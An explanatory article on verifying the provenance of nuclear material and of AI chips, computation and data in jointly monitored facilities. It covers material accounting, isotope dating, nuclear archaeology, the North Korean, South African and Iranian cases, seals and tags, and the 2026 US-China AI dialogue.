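# Verifying the Provenance of Nuclear Material, AI Chips, Computation and Data in Jointly Monitored Facilities

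## What provenance means and which facilities are monitored jointly

The provenance of an item or record is its origin and everything that has happened to it since. In arms control, the term covers the history of something that one state holds and another wants to check, such as a canister of plutonium or a nuclear warhead. Researchers have more recently applied the idea to the specialised chips on which developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models, the computations those chips perform, and the data and models involved.

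An inspector measures a sealed container of plutonium in a foreign store. A year later she returns, finds a container with the same number on the same shelf, and needs to know whether it is the one she measured. She could measure it again, but a store may hold hundreds of containers, and each measurement takes time and may reveal more than the owner agreed to show. In practice she relies heavily on the number, the seal, the camera recordings and the logbook, all of which have been in a building that somebody else controls since her last visit.

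### Four separate claims

An owner who declares that everything is in order is making four claims. Identity means that the container is the one in the record. Origin means that the plutonium came from the reactor the owner named, or that a chip came from the factory on its invoice. History means that nobody has opened, moved or swapped the item since the last check. Completeness means that the owner has declared everything of that kind it holds.

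Evidence for one claim may not support the others. An unbroken seal supports the claimed history only from the day the inspector applied it. A correct serial number supports the claimed identity, but the container may still be empty. If inspectors lose access for a time, as they did in Iran in 2025, later visits may not fill the gap in the history.

Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish. An inspector who doubts an object's identity, origin or history can examine it again, but completeness concerns objects that she has never seen and that may not exist. Suppose a store holds 100 declared containers and the owner has secretly emptied one. An inspector who opens 20 at random has a one-in-five chance of finding it, and she can improve the odds by opening more. She cannot calculate her odds of finding an undeclared building in this way, because she has no list to sample from. *Verification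 for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material stays in civil use, at first designed its inspection system around declared plants. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the rules through agreements called Additional Protocols, which require states to declare certain non-nuclear sites as well and make it politically much easier for inspectors to visit suspect locations. Inspectors still depend partly on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them.

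Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations, and any undiscovered violations would be missing from the count.

### The conflict between host and inspector

The host owns or operates the facility, and the inspector is the foreign state or international body that checks it. Papers on AI often call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state takes both roles.

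Inspectors need detailed evidence, but it can expose secrets that the host wants to protect. A radiation measurement precise enough to show that a warhead is genuine may also reveal its design. A full log of a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, would show how large the run was but also reveal methods that the developer wants to keep from rivals. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. The inspector and the host also each have reason to doubt instruments, such as cameras, that the other supplied.

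Baker argues that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all of them agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The precedent is good for disclosing a data centre's location but weaker for disclosing what happens inside, because the location of a missile base reveals far less than the contents of a server. Baker acknowledges this, and says the optimistic conclusion depends on someone first developing private, secure and affordable ways to inspect AI hardware.

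### Kinds of jointly monitored facility

A jointly monitored facility is a site on one state's territory that another state or an international body has an agreed right to inspect or monitor.

Plants under IAEA safeguards form the largest group of jointly monitored facilities. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA verification. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration through material accounting, surveillance and visits. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the agency's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

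At bilateral arms-control sites, by contrast, the parties inspect each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used inspectors from the parties themselves 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, and those institutions relied on remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and shows associations only, but the pattern is plausible because mutual visits are harder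 to arrange among a hundred states than between two.

In a multinational fuel facility, several governments jointly own or control a plant or a stock of reactor fuel. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, and their company, Urenco, still operates. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium stored at a plant in Kazakhstan. Shared ownership lets partners see each other's work, but it also makes that work somewhat harder to keep secret. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor to the enrichment project, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan.

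Data centres with foreign-controlled chips are the newest kind, and they fit the definition only in part. The United States licenses the export of advanced AI chips and can attach conditions to their use abroad, as it has in the United Arab Emirates. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These are export controls that a supplier state imposes on buyers, not a treaty under which two governments check each other. The "mutually verified data center" that Harack and colleagues describe, which is still only a proposal, would be closer to a treaty site. Both sides would check it, and it would run computations without exposing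 either side's secrets.

No publicly known facility appears to combine nuclear and AI monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour monitoring AI through a new organisation modelled partly on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. They oppose adding AI to the IAEA's duties.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Much of the evidence about a chip or a computation consists of digital records, and anyone can edit an ordinary digital record without leaving a trace. Three cryptographic tools make such edits detectable. They work equally well on a nuclear logbook, so suppose the host records the container on the shelf as "Container 17, 2.31 kg".

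A hash function turns any record into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. With the function SHA-256, "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different records with the same SHA-256 hash. An inspector who kept the hash of the host's record last year can therefore hash the record again today and compare the two. If the host has changed a figure from 2.31 to 2.13, the hashes will not match.

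A digital signature ties the record to its author. The host keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The host's computer combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature. As long as the private key stays secret, anyone with the public key can confirm that the host signed exactly this record.

A commitment fixes a record without revealing it yet. The host could give the inspector a hash of its record and withhold the record itself until an agreed date. But if the inspector knows the wording and knows that the weight is below 10 kg, there are only about a thousand possible weights in steps of 10 grams, and a laptop can hash all of them in a moment and find the match. The host therefore adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, which makes guessing infeasible. On the agreed date, the host reveals both the record and the random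 number, and the inspector recomputes the hash to check that the record has not changed.

All three tools protect a record from later alteration, but none of them ensures that it was accurate when it was made. If container 17 held 1.31 kg on the day of the entry, the host signed and committed to a false record, and only measuring the container would reveal this. In the same way, a data centre's log may differ from what its chips did, even if nobody has altered it.

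### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Writers on AI verification often borrow from nuclear practice, and several objects in the two fields correspond fairly well.

| Nuclear object | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Material needs industrial processing before a new use; a chip needs only new software |
| Seal on a container | Digital signature on a record | A seal guards the only copy of its contents; a signature leaves other copies unguarded |
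| Material balance: stock in the books against stock measured | Compute balance: what the chips could have computed against the work declared | Missing material still exists somewhere; a finished computation may leave no physical trace |

The analogy is strongest between chips and nuclear material, because both are physical and hard to produce. Harack and colleagues base their proposals on chips because controls on a physical asset are easier to apply than controls on data or algorithms. Baker points out that nuclear inspectors still have an advantage, because uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

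The comparison is even weaker for data and models. Stealing plutonium reduces the amount left, which a careful measurement can detect, but copying a trained model leaves the original with the same hash and a valid signature. Inspectors can therefore account for every declared copy without knowing whether others exist elsewhere, which makes it even harder to establish that an inventory of digital objects is complete.

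The analogy between chips and nuclear material is also weak when it comes to their use. Uranium enriched for a power reactor cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, which takes time and a plant that inspectors may notice. A cluster of chips can switch from work on a medical model to work on a cyberweapon in the seconds it takes to load another program. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting chips with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. Nuclear technology also has both civil and military uses, so the contrast is less sharp, but inspectors can at least measure how far a sample of uranium is from weapon grade. They have no such scale for the danger of a computation. And while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics that does not change, the threshold for chips shifts as better algorithms let the same hardware produce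 more capable models.

How much these differences matter depends partly on what an agreement has to cover. Baker considered training runs that need industrial numbers of specialised chips and concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. Harack and colleagues make the harsher assumptions that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve quickly. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate concerns technical and political feasibility and assumes that governments want to achieve this.

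### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry then confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

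Days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their wording, which is almost identical except that the White House uses the term "Super Intelligence". The published text on AI gives neither side a right to enter a data centre, count chips or examine records.

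Bessent described the next exchange on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Sharing testing methods would not by itself let either side confirm that the other had carried out a test. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

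Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), mentions neither AI nor inspection.

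A single report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the 27th as the date of the exchange due by November. Neither government appears to have published a result from it or announced any right to inspect the other's AI facilities. Trump and Xi are expected to meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and may take the matter up themselves there.

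## Checking a first declaration of nuclear material

A state's baseline declaration is its first statement to the IAEA of what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors build every later account on this declaration, so if the state omits 5 kg of plutonium from it, their accounts will also omit the plutonium and still balance.

A state's declaration can be accurate about everything it lists and still leave material out. If a state owns 20 kg of plutonium but lists only 12 kg, and inspectors find and measure all 12 kg, its declaration is correct but incomplete. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the Additional Protocols grew out of a programme, begun in 1993, to check completeness as well as correctness.

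Inspectors first obtain the declaration and examine the plant's design and operating records. They then measure the stock and test whether the history the state describes could have produced it.

### Plant designs and operating records

The state fills in a questionnaire for each plant about its layout, the material it handles and the route that material takes. Inspectors visit to confirm the answers and use them to decide where to measure.

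A plant's design limits how much nuclear material it could have made. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993) gives a rule of thumb that a reactor built to produce plutonium makes about one gram for each megawatt-day of heat. A 25-megawatt reactor that ran at full power for 300 days would have made about 7.5 kg. This is close to the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, the approximate amount at which inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a first bomb. At one-fifth power over the same period, the reactor would have made 1.5 kg. Inspectors cannot tell from the building what power the reactor ran at, so they turn to the operating records.

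Fetter suggests asking for the fuel loaded, the energy drawn from it, the reactor's power, and the flow and temperature of its coolant over time. Inspectors can check these figures against one another, because the coolant's flow and temperature determine how much heat it carries away. They can also compare the figures with records from elsewhere in the industry, such as those of uranium purchases, electricity use and reprocessing (the chemical treatment that extracts plutonium from used fuel).

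People who knew the plant well could still invent a consistent history. A state could hide separated plutonium by claiming that the reactor still contained its first load of fuel and concealing the fuel it had removed. It could also disguise the production of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, as the production of a larger amount of reactor fuel that would have needed the same amounts of natural uranium and enrichment work.

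Old paper records offer some protection against forgery, because laboratories can compare their paper, ink and signatures with those of other documents from the period. Recent computer files offer less, because an operator could alter them without trace unless an inspector had kept a hash of them at the time.

### The material balance

Inspectors next compare the books with the stock. They treat each plant, or part of a plant, as an account with an opening and a closing date, and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

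MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include any plutonium that a reactor makes, and shipments include measured waste and losses through radioactive decay. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends it with 57 kg. According to its records it should hold 60 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

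In a store of sealed containers, the MUF should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other figure. In a plant that dissolves and mixes its material, inspectors expect some difference, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. The MUF can even be negative, when there appears to be more material than expected. Inspectors therefore need to know whether measurement error alone could explain the missing 3 kg.

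For a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects the errors in a balance to have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of about 1 per cent of throughput. For a throughput of 800 kg, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If nobody has taken anything, the MUF will be within 8 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time, so a MUF of 3 kg is unremarkable.

Inspectors must also decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest balances, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 13 kg. A theft of exactly that amount would raise an alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to push the result down as up. For inspectors to miss no more than 5 per cent of thefts, the amount stolen must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 26 kg.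 That is more than three significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg would raise an alarm only about one time in four.

Lowering one error rate raises the other. The IAEA generally wants very few false alarms, since each could amount to a false accusation, and its glossary gives 1 per cent as an example. At that false-alarm rate, with 5 per cent of thefts still missed, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect rises to about 32 kg. The treaty does not set these figures. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the model safeguards agreement left its key terms undefined, and an advisory group of technical experts spent several years working out how to quantify them.

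Repeating the measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated scale. An operator who understands this could remove a few kilograms, leave the books unchanged and hope that inspectors blame the shortfall on measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for).

An operator could instead falsify the books so that the MUF stays near zero. Inspectors would then have to measure the containers themselves, and the IAEA has a formula for how many to choose:

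n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty. If a store has 100 containers of 2 kg each, a thief must empty four to obtain 8 kg. An inspector who accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing all four must check 53. If the thief instead takes 80 grams from every container, checking any one of them can reveal the theft, but only with an instrument precise enough to detect that 4 per cent is missing.

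Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argued that the crises over undeclared plants had drawn attention away from accounting, which was still the foundation of safeguards. Accounting problems are greatest in large plants, where the statistically acceptable losses can amount to several bombs' worth of material, as Göttsche and Glaser note in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*. They expect that inspectors would need to add measures such as a permanent presence on site.

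Even a government with full access to its own secrets may be unable to account for all its plutonium. In 2009 the United States had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records implied, equal to 300 significant quantities. Nobody knows whether the missing plutonium ever existed. The estimate of how much plutonium went into the waste at Hanford, one of the production sites, had risen from 1.1 to 4 tonnes. A foreign inspector who found such a gap could not tell from the accounts alone whether it came from poor bookkeeping or a hidden stock.

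### Dating the separation of plutonium

The material itself provides evidence independent of the operator's records. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes, so the mixture indicates how the operator ran the reactor. Reprocessing leaves the mixture almost unchanged, because isotopes of one element behave nearly alike in chemical reactions. The plutonium in a product and the traces of plutonium in the waste should therefore have the same isotope mixture if both came from the same batch of fuel.

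One isotope, plutonium-241, also helps show how long ago the plutonium was reprocessed. It decays into americium-241, another element, with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate.

Let N be the number of plutonium-241 atoms at separation. The decay constant λ, the fraction that decays per unit of time, is ln 2 divided by 14.35, or 0.0483 per year. After t years, N × e^(−λt) atoms of plutonium-241 remain, and N × (1 − e^(−λt)) have become americium. Americium-241 also decays, but with a half-life of more than 400 years, so the calculation can ignore this over short periods. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the ratio R of americium to plutonium-241:

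R = e^(λt) − 1, and therefore t = ln(1 + R) / λ

Suppose an inspector takes three samples from a plant whose owner declares a single separation, and finds ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. These ratios correspond to separations about 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9 years ago. The inspector does not need to know the original amount of plutonium, because it cancels out of the ratio.

The calculation assumes that reprocessing removed all the americium. If some remained, the sample will look older than it is. A mixture of two batches gives a single age between the ages of the two. The result dates only the most recent chemical separation, so old plutonium that has been purified again will look new. It also does not show when the reactor ran or how much plutonium it made.

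### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's first declaration, in 1992, listed about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity. The government said it had separated the plutonium in one operation, but samples that IAEA inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear site indicated more than one. The agency then asked for more evidence from the reprocessing plant, its waste streams and its waste stores. North Korea granted only some of the requests, but according to Göttsche and Glaser, the measurements that inspectors did make confirmed their suspicions.

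The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. Traces with three different ages could come from three experiments with a few grams each or from three operations that yielded kilograms. Inspectors needed the waste or a reliable history of the reactor to estimate the quantity. Fetter wrote in 1993 that some Western analysts believed North Korea had already produced a significant quantity, while others only suspected it.

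The United States then prioritized limiting future production. Its 1994 agreement with North Korea froze plutonium production for eight years but left the questions about the first declaration unresolved.

### Nuclear archaeology

Inspectors who cannot see the waste may still be able to examine the reactor. Nuclear archaeology is the reconstruction of past production from physical traces in nuclear plants. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also strike the graphite or steel that stays in the reactor throughout its life, and a small fraction of them create long-lived radioactive atoms in it. The more neutrons the material has been exposed to, the more of these atoms a sample will contain, so inspectors can use samples to estimate past production without relying on the operators' logs.

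Fetter looked for isotopes that last at least a century, are scarce in nature, do not escape as gas and could not have leaked out of the fuel. Of 67 long-lived candidates, only ten met all his conditions. He preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59 for graphite, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 for steel. Carbon-14 is less suitable for graphite, even though graphite is almost pure carbon, because neutrons also make it from nitrogen, and the amount of nitrogen in the reactor changes over time.

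Inspectors can also measure the ratio between two isotopes of one trace impurity in the graphite. Neutrons change this ratio in a predictable way, so inspectors don't need to know how much of the impurity was there at the start.

After sampling several places, inspectors use a computer model of the reactor to convert the neutron count into an amount of plutonium. Laboratories can measure the atoms to within a few per cent, but Fetter estimated that gaps in the operating record, the design information and the model would limit overall accuracy to about 10 per cent. He conceded that this might seem optimistic. The estimate also depends on the host supplying details of the reactor's design and operation.

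A 10 per cent error is tolerable for a small programme but not for a large one. If a reactor made 40 kg of plutonium, the uncertainty is 4 kg, or half a significant quantity. If it made 5 tonnes, the uncertainty is 500 kg, enough to hide more than 60 significant quantities. Some reactors also made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, and the traces do not show which product the neutrons went into. Inspectors can check only whether the declared amounts of both are consistent with the total.

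Fetter proposed a different test for uranium. Enrichment divides natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a leftover, called tails, with less. By his calculation, 1,000 kg of tails containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could remain from making either 5.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel. Tails from making weapon-grade uranium contain less of a rarer isotope, uranium-234, because making weapon-grade uranium takes a longer chain of enrichment stages, which draws off more of that isotope. Their ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is 10 to 12 per cent higher than in tails from making reactor fuel.

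Natural ores, however, can differ in their uranium-234 content by more than 10 per cent. An inspector who does not know where the uranium came from could mistake an unusual ore for evidence of bomb production. Fetter thought the technique might still be useful.

Nuclear archaeology is still more a research field than a routine inspection tool. In *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014) argued for a dedicated programme to resolve uncertainties about past production. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) proposes studying radioactive waste from reprocessing plants as well as reactor parts. Göttsche and Glaser found no mention of the methods in any nuclear-armed state's declarations of its material. They urge governments to keep samples when dismantling old reactors, since nobody can take them afterwards. They also see a political advantage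 in the methods, because inspectors can study an old reactor without direct access to the material in weapons.

### South Africa after 1991

South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and placed the material under IAEA safeguards. Its programme lasted about twenty years and produced six or seven devices. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, inspectors had to determine whether it had declared all its highly enriched uranium.

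The government destroyed its documents on the weapons days before IAEA inspectors arrived in 1993. But it kept thousands of pages on the uranium components and the production of the material, which were more useful for checking the accounts. Inspectors compared the records with the stock and found differences at both the high-enrichment and low-enrichment plants.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew exactly how much uranium-235 the tails contained. Small errors matter because the quantity of tails is so large. In a hypothetical stock of 1,000 tonnes, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content would shift the balance by 100 kg of uranium-235, or four significant quantities. The IAEA spent several years measuring South Africa's tails and eventually stated that it had accounted for all the highly enriched uranium.

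This result was much stronger than the one in North Korea, largely because South Africa supplied records and gave access. But the IAEA acknowledged some remaining uncertainty. It found "no indications to suggest that the initial inventory is incomplete", which leaves open the possibility of a small hidden stock that left no sign. Special monitoring continued until 2004, and the agency did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. Göttsche and Glaser expect the same work to be far harder in the larger nuclear-armed states.

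### The particles found at Natanz

Inspectors can also look for traces of activities that a state has left out of its records. They wipe a surface with a very clean piece of cotton and send the cotton to a laboratory. A speck carried in from another plant could give a false result, so one inspector handles the cotton while another assists, and they first swipe their own hands and clothes as a test.

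The laboratory can dissolve the whole swipe and measure its average composition, or it can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The average may hide a highly enriched particle that particle analysis would find. For example, if a swipe holds 99 particles of natural uranium and one equally large particle enriched to 90 per cent, the average enrichment is about 1.6 per cent, which would not suggest bomb material.

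Swipe sampling became central to inspections in Iran in 2003. That February, Iran acknowledged that it was building two plants at Natanz to enrich uranium with fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. In March it refused to let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where it had made centrifuge parts. By the time it allowed sampling in August, it had renovated part of the site. The swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. These particles did not match the material Iran had declared, as the IAEA told Iranian officials in September. Inspectors also found enriched uranium particles at Natanz.

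Iran said that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts and that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent with centrifuges. The alternative was that Iran had secretly enriched uranium itself or imported enriched uranium without declaring it.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) assessed about 300 samples, and several findings supported Iran's account. Imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, while parts made in Iran carried mainly low-enriched uranium. Particles enriched to around 54 per cent appeared on imported parts and, in small numbers, in equipment at a Natanz plant that had not yet started operating. Samples from the workshop and from stored imported parts contained uranium enriched to up to 70 per cent but almost no depleted uranium, which local enrichment would normally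 have left behind.

Other findings were harder to explain. Particles enriched to about 36 per cent were found mainly in one room of the workshop, where they greatly outnumbered particles at other enrichment levels. Information from the country that had supplied most of the parts also suggested that some of the highly enriched particles had come from elsewhere. The agency concluded that the evidence tended to support Iran's account for much of the contamination but did not rule out undeclared enrichment or imports.

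Press reports also suggested that the contamination came from imported equipment. Five months before that assessment, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the IAEA had traced the parts to Pakistan and that the contamination appeared to match uranium enriched there. Nine months after the assessment, an unnamed Western diplomat said in an Associated Press report, *Tests Support Iran’s Claims on Uranium* (Los Angeles Times, 2005), that tests had linked the highly enriched traces to imported equipment. But in early 2006 the IAEA (2006) was still investigating the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones.

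Although the particles had a largely innocent explanation, Iran's earlier declarations were false. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop in 1999 and 2002, after repeatedly denying any such tests.

### Why origin requires reference samples

Mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by mass, can show that a particle contains 54 per cent uranium-235, but not which plant produced it. *Nuclear Forensics*, by Mayer and Glaser, describes how analysts use measurable properties of nuclear material to learn about its history, usually after someone finds it outside official control. To identify the source, analysts also need samples or data from the plants that might have made the material.

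The Iranian case depended on such a comparison. Many of the particles contained more uranium-236 than usual. This isotope forms in reactors, so the excess suggested that somebody had enriched uranium recovered from used fuel. Data from a possible country of origin also showed raised uranium-236, but at a different level. The IAEA at first had to rely on information from the supplier state, and it asked to take its own samples there for independent analysis.

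States have reasons to refuse. The composition of their material may reveal how they run their reactors and enrichment plants, and Göttsche and Glaser warn that environmental samples from nuclear-armed states could reveal other secrets. A government that provided a reference sample could also be blamed if matching material later appeared on the black market or in another country's weapons programme.

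One compromise is for each state to keep its own library of reference data and answer questions about particular samples. This protects the data, but the inspector must then trust the state's answer, and a denial is weak evidence from a government that may have supplied the material illegally. Even an honest failure to find a match rules out only the batches in the library, since other batches from the same plant may differ if it switched to a different ore or recycled fuel.

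## Tags, seals and custody records

An inspector can rely on last year's measurement of a plutonium container only if she is sure that nobody has since opened it or swapped it for another. The IAEA calls this assurance "continuity of knowledge". It depends on the chain of custody, which is the documented and protected sequence of places, handlers and containers the material has passed through.

Inspectors identify a container by a tag, a mark or natural feature that is hard to copy or transfer. This makes it harder for the host to present a different container under the same number. The inspectors close the container with a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened it, for example to remove the contents, and record what the seal looks like. The operator logs each movement, because a container could spend a month in another building and return with its tag and seal intact. On their next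 visit, the inspectors compare the tag, the seal and the log with their own record.

Tags and seals preserve the value of a measurement but cannot replace it. *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn, 2017) describes a one-day exercise in which disarmament specialists planned the inspection of a nuclear weapon in a closed container. Several of them stressed that tags and seals would mean little unless inspectors also measured what was inside, and nobody disagreed. They also discussed whether to measure or seal first. If inspectors measure a container on Monday and seal it on Tuesday, they cannot rule out a swap on Monday night. Sealing first closes this gap if the instrument can measure through the container wall.

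### Metal and fibre-optic seals

The most common type of seal is the loop seal. An inspector threads a wire through the container's fastenings and locks both ends into a small body. Someone can still cut the wire, so the seal is meant to make the cut visible. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) sets out two of the IAEA's requirements: nobody should be able to make a convincing copy of the seal, or to remove and replace the wire without leaving a trace.

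The IAEA has used a copper and brass wire seal since the 1960s. A coin-sized cap snaps onto a base and encloses the ends of the wire. Before the seal leaves headquarters, staff add an identification number and random scratches to the metal. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, these marks are on the inside surfaces, so the host cannot see them while the seal is closed. When the inspector returns, she checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna, where specialists examine it. In 2021, the agency checked more than 17,000 passive seals, which need no power.

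These seals are cheap and sturdy, but the inspector has to put a new seal on the container before she knows whether the old one was genuine. If an examination in Vienna later shows that the old seal was counterfeit, somebody may have changed the contents before the new seal went on.

Inspectors can check fibre-optic loop seals on the spot. Harvey's *An In Situ Verifiable Security Seal System for International Safeguards* describes a loop of cable containing many plastic fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, a serrated blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light passes only through the uncut fibres and produces a pattern of bright dots, which she photographs. On her next visit she takes another photograph and compares the two. Because the cuts are random, neither she nor the host can easily make a second seal with the same pattern. The IAEA has used a seal of this kind, called COBRA,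 alongside metal seals.

The IAEA is replacing its metal seals with the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough plastic. A handheld reader compares unique patterns etched into the seal's parts with reference photographs, so an inspector learns at once whether someone has tampered with the seal. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, give more timely results as one reason for wanting checks in the field. The IAEA planned to expand use of the seal from 2023, and in August 2025 it described the replacement as still gradual.

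A more sensitive seal can also raise more false alarms. White and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, built a prototype containing coloured beads that turn black when air reaches them. Drilling into the seal or pulling out its wire triggers the change, and the random arrangement of the beads identifies each seal. The IAEA had asked for a seal that could last up to three years, but the prototypes darkened even without tampering. After three or four months at room temperature, some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for tampered seals. The team traced the problem to the soft plugs through which the wire enters. A loop seal needs those plugs, and none of the alternative designs they tried solved the problem.

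### Electronic seals

Unlike a metal seal, an electronic seal records when somebody opened it. It sends pulses of light through a fibre-optic loop and records each interruption in an encrypted log. If the log shows an opening from 10:00 to 10:20, inspectors can check those times against the operator's records and any camera images. The log makes the seal useful for a door or container that the operator has to open regularly, and the operator can close the same seal again each time.

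The IAEA is replacing its older electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which was in use at eight facilities in four states as of the agency's August 2025 report. The agency reported availability above 99.9 per cent for its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems. It calculates availability from system failures, so the figure is evidence of reliability but not of resistance to tampering.

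Electronic seals need power, and the host has to accept foreign electronics in its building. Dunn notes that safety concerns about devices that might impart energy to a nuclear weapon could also limit the use of electronic tags and seals. Any seal must also allow staff to open the container quickly in an emergency.

In a large store, inspectors can protect many containers at once with a laser curtain, which detects anything that enters a defined area, such as a row of casks holding used reactor fuel. The IAEA had installed these systems at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024 and considers them an efficient alternative to sealing each cask. But one unexplained entry can raise doubts about every cask in the row.

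### Tags that are hard to copy

A painted number is easy to read but easy to copy. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of British government research, reports the view that a skilled counterfeiter could copy any commercially supplied tag. The British researchers were therefore working on tags with random patterns. They also noted that seals generally need tags, because a host could replace the whole seal. The Hydra Seal from Savannah River National Laboratory combines tag and seal in a clear acrylic cube with three-dimensional features that are difficult to counterfeit. The US government funded the seal for possible use in arms control.

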